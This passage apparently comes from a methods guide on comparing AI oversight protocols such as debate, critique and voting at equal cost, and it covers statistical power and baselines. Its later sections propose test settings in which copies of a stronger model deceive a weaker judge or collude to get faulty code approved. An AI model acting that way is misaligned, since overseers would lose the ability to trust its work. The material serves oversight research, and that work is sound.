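Baselines need as much care as the protocol. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate agents with simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The simple strategies included retrying when a program failed the example tests, and starting with a cheap model and moving to a more expensive one after a failure. The best elaborate agent was not significantly more accurate than retrying with gradually more random output, and one of the agents cost over 50 times as much as that strategy. Kapoor and colleagues said they knew of no paper that had compared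 its agent with these strategies.

A fair rule is to give every method the same number of attempts at tuning its prompt and settings, using questions that the team leaves out of the final test. Leaked test examples are easy to miss. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), researchers ran an agent from a benchmark's official code and had to discard the results after discovering that the agent's prompt contained examples from the benchmark.

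### A ladder of conditions

A team can find out which part of a debate helps by adding its parts one at a time. The costs below come from the earlier worked example, with three speeches per side in the last two rows. The accuracies are invented.

| Condition | What it tests | Cost per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The starting point | 0.2 cents | 70% |
| Vote of seven verdicts from the judge | More attempts | 1.4 cents | 73% |
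| Stronger model's verdict | More ability | 1.0 cents | 79% |
| One critique, then the judge | An objection to check | 1.2 cents | 78% |
| Double consultancy, then the judge | A full case for each side | 7.3 cents | 79% |
| Debate, then the judge | Replies | 8.2 cents | 81% |

In this example, a single critique beats the judge alone by eight points for one cent, and debate beats the judge alone by 11 points for eight cents. Going from the critique to debate therefore costs another seven cents for three points, which is worth paying only if a correct verdict is worth about $2.30. Comparing debate only with the judge alone would make it seem worth buying once a correct verdict is worth about 73 cents.

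The vote and the stronger model's verdict are alternatives to the conditions below them, not parts of those conditions. The vote shows how well the judge could have done without any argument, and the stronger model's verdict shows the same for the model that writes the arguments. The team should also record the critic's own verdict, which costs nothing extra and shows whether the judge improves on it.

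Comparing debate with double consultancy isolates the effect of the debaters' replies to each other only if the consultants write as much as the debaters. Jiang and colleagues gave each consultant five turns, the same as in their debates, and showed the arguments in random order in case the judge favoured whichever came first or last.

### Accuracy at several budgets

Testing protocols at only one budget can mislead, even if each protocol gets the same budget. Suppose that on some harder task, the opening speeches of a debate confuse the judge and the replies clear things up. The invented figures below compare a vote among the judge's verdicts with debates of one, two and three rounds, and with two three-round debates.

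| Budget per question | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 cents | 74% | 70% |
| 4.9 cents | 75% | 74% |
| 8.2 cents | 75% | 78% |
| 16.4 cents | 75% | 80% |

The winner changes at a budget somewhere between five and eight cents, so a paper that tested only the smallest budget would report that voting wins, and one that tested only the largest would report that debate wins by five points.

Now suppose the stronger model's verdict costs one cent and is right 79% of the time. It dominates everything in the table except the pair of debates, meaning that it is both cheaper and more accurate. The options that nothing dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a buyer needs to consider only those. Ranking options by accuracy divided by cost can mislead the buyer, because a very cheap method can have an excellent ratio and still be too inaccurate to use.

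Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, found a real pair of curves that cross. They compared majority voting with a method in which a model checks each of its solutions several times and picks the one with the best score. With 32 checks per solution, the checking method needed only a quarter as many solutions as voting to reach the same accuracy on competition maths problems. But if each check can be twice as long as a solution, one solution with its checks costs as much as

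1 + 2 × 32 = 65

solutions without them. Once the researchers counted the checks, the method needed 8 times as much compute to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. Voting had stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so checking was the better use of a very large budget.

Spending more can also be a waste. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents. The most expensive run was on the frontier for only one benchmark. In 21 of 36 comparisons, letting a model reason for longer did not improve its accuracy.

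### How many questions are enough

Many of the differences in this field are only a few percentage points, and small experiments cannot detect them. If a method is right about 75% of the time, the standard error of its score on *n* questions is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / *n*).

Singhi and colleagues' maths results are based on 128 questions, which gives a single method's accuracy a standard error of 3.8 points. If two methods answer separate samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 11 points (1.96 × 5.4).

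To plan a study, a team can turn the calculation around. Suppose it wants 80% power to detect a gain of δ, which means that it would find a real gain of that size four times out of five. The formula given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, then amounts to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / δ²,

where *V* is the variance of the difference on a single question. For separate samples at 75% accuracy, *V* is 0.375, so detecting a gain of three points takes about 3,300 questions per method.

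Giving both methods the same questions usually makes the test much more sensitive, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. In that case *V* is *d* − δ², where *d* is the share of questions that only one method gets right. If *d* is 10%, about 860 questions are enough. The methods would then differ on about 86 of them, and a three-point gain for debate would mean that only debate was right on about 56 questions and only the other method was right on about 30.

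When two methods are tested on the same questions, the number of questions needed to detect a difference depends on how often only one method is right. In Hu and colleagues' results, only one of voting and debate was right on 28% of the questions with Llama and on 20% with Ministral. At those rates, detecting a three-point gain would take about 2,400 questions with Llama and 1,700 with Ministral, but Hu and colleagues used 300. Gupta and colleagues used 100. Their step-checking system was right 4.8 points more often than the vote of eight, counting only the questions each method answered, but the 95% interval ran from 8.2 points worse to 18.5 points better.

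These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same story are not, since a judge who misunderstands the story may get several wrong. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test. Repeated answers to one question also need to be grouped, but they still help by averaging out the model's randomness. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

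A team that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam. When corrected for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and comparing the models question by question might have settled some of these gaps.

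*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes further safeguards that would suit oversight experiments. One is to compare a method with a second run of itself, which should show no difference. Another is to include a case with a known effect. In code review, the team could give the judge an input that makes the program fail. If even that did not improve the verdicts, the experiment could not be expected to detect the benefit of a debate. The team should also state in advance how small a difference it would treat as no difference, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small.

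### Dishonest AIs, different judges and overlapping gains

An experiment with only honest AIs leaves out the main argument for complex protocols. A team could run every condition in three settings:

- All the AIs try to give the right verdict.
- Every copy of the stronger model tries to get faulty programs accepted, except a critic or opponent, which tries to win.
- Every copy, including the critic or opponent, tries to get faulty programs accepted.

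The second setting assumes that competition is enough to make one copy expose another. Instructions in a prompt can't test that assumption, so the third setting shows what happens if it is false. The misleading AI could write several drafts and choose the one that best persuades a copy of the judge. Those drafts are part of the simulated attack, so the compute used to write them should not count against the protocol.

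The team should report separately how often the judge accepts faulty work and how often it rejects sound work, since the two errors are rarely equally harmful. Benchmarks can also give the same score to failures that differ in harm. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines a task and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

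A fair comparison needs several judges to show whether a protocol still helps as the gap in ability widens. It also needs several wordings of the judge's instructions, because a simpler prompt removed about half of debate's lead in the main experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

Averages can also hide which questions improved. Suppose the judge alone makes 300 mistakes, of which a critique corrects 100 and a debate 110. If 95 of the corrections are the same, the debate mostly repeats the critique's results at greater cost. If only 40 are the same, the two methods often correct different mistakes, and using both might be worthwhile. The team should also count new mistakes, because the methods may differ in how many correct verdicts they change to wrong ones.

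The difficulty of the test questions also affects the comparison. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted exam questions by how often a model solved them in 20 attempts. Using 15 to 20 times as much computation as a single answer improved accuracy by 9.0 points on the hardest questions but only 2.2 on the easiest. A test made up mostly of easy questions would therefore make all methods that use a lot of computation look inefficient.

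### Objections to equal budgets

Comparing methods at equal spending per question can be unfair to one that needs training first. The comparison should report training and running costs separately and calculate how much use would justify the training. When Kapoor and colleagues tuned an agent's prompt to reduce its running costs in 2024, the tuning paid for itself after about 1,350 tasks. For oversight, suppose that training a critic costs $50,000 and makes verdicts two percentage points more accurate, and that a correct verdict is worth $5. The training then adds an average of ten cents to the value of each verdict, so it pays for itself after 500,000 verdicts if the running cost stays the same. The rival methods should also get an extra $50,000, perhaps for training the judge.

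Any comparison in dollars depends on prices, which can change. The price of OpenAI's o3 model had fallen by 80% by the time Kapoor and colleagues published their leaderboard. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when they measured cost in tokens, but for only one when they measured it in dollars.

Uneven price changes also alter the methods' relative costs. If the strong model in the worked example became 80% cheaper and the weak judge did not, a debate would cost as much as about 10 of the judge's verdicts instead of 41. If researchers publish the number of input and output tokens each model used, anyone can recalculate the costs later.

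### A complete study of code review

Suppose a team wants to know whether debate is worth its cost for code review today. It collects 2,000 programming tasks written after the models' training data ends, with one AI-written program for each. Half the programs are correct, so approving every program would score 50%. The team sets aside another 200 programs for tuning. The judge and the stronger model both see the task and the program, and neither can run code.

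Hidden tests determine which programs count as correct, but tests can be wrong, as they were in BigCodeBench. Programmers therefore review 300 programs, some chosen at random and the rest chosen from those where most methods' verdicts contradict the test results. At the earlier estimate of $33 per review, this costs about $10,000.

The team then runs eight conditions, with costs from the worked example. When a condition produces several verdicts, the team averages the judge's or model's probabilities, which avoids ties.

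| Condition | Cost per program |
|---|---|
| Judge, 1 verdict | 0.2 cents |
| Judge, 41 verdicts | 8.2 cents |
| Stronger model, 1 verdict | 1.0 cents |
| Stronger model, 8 verdicts | 8.0 cents |
| One critique, then the judge | 1.2 cents |
| Six separate critiques, each with a verdict from the judge | 7.4 cents |
| Double consultancy with three speeches each, then the judge | 7.3 cents |
| Three-round debate, then the judge | 8.2 cents |

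Testing at smaller budgets as well adds little expense, because the team can take votes over subsets of the verdicts it already has and ask the judge for a verdict after each round of a debate.

One pass through all eight conditions costs about $830. Covering every combination of three judges of different strength, two wordings of the judge's instructions and the three honesty settings takes 18 passes, or about $15,000. If the models reason at length before replying, the total could reach about $70,000.

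The most important comparison is between debate and one critique. If a correct verdict is worth $3.50, a two-point gain justifies debate's extra seven cents, so the team sets that threshold in advance. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judges that benefited from debate gave different verdicts after a critique than after a full debate on at most 6% of questions. At that rate, 1,170 programs would give 80% power to detect a two-point gain. The team uses 2,000 because debate and voting are likely to differ more often. If they differ on 20% of programs, the team can detect a gain of about three points.

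The threshold depends on how much a correct verdict is worth. At $35, a gain of only 0.2 points would pay for the debate, but detecting it would take about 118,000 programs. No affordable study could include that many, so the buyer would have to act on the best available estimate.

The results would favour debate if it beat every rival at about eight cents and beat one critique by at least two points, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The lead should also hold under both wordings and for both judges weaker than the debaters. The claim that debate beats every rival needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because one failed comparison refutes it. Singling out a rival because debate happened to beat it would need a correction.

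The results would count against debate if the whole interval for its gain over one critique were below two points. Another reason not to use debate for honest AIs would be if eight verdicts from the stronger model, or six critiques, did at least as well. If double consultancy matched debate, the debaters' replies to each other would have added nothing. An interval that included both zero and two points would be inconclusive, and the team would need more programs.

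Debate might also lose to the cheaper method when the AIs are honest but let through far fewer faulty programs when the stronger model misleads the judge. With 1,000 faulty programs, the study could detect a difference of about four percentage points in the share let through if the methods gave different verdicts on 20% of them. Given that pattern of results, a buyer who trusted the stronger model would choose the cheaper method, while one who didn't might pay for debate. But if debate's advantage disappeared when the opponent joined in the deception, the buyer would need some other reason to believe that the opponent would expose it.
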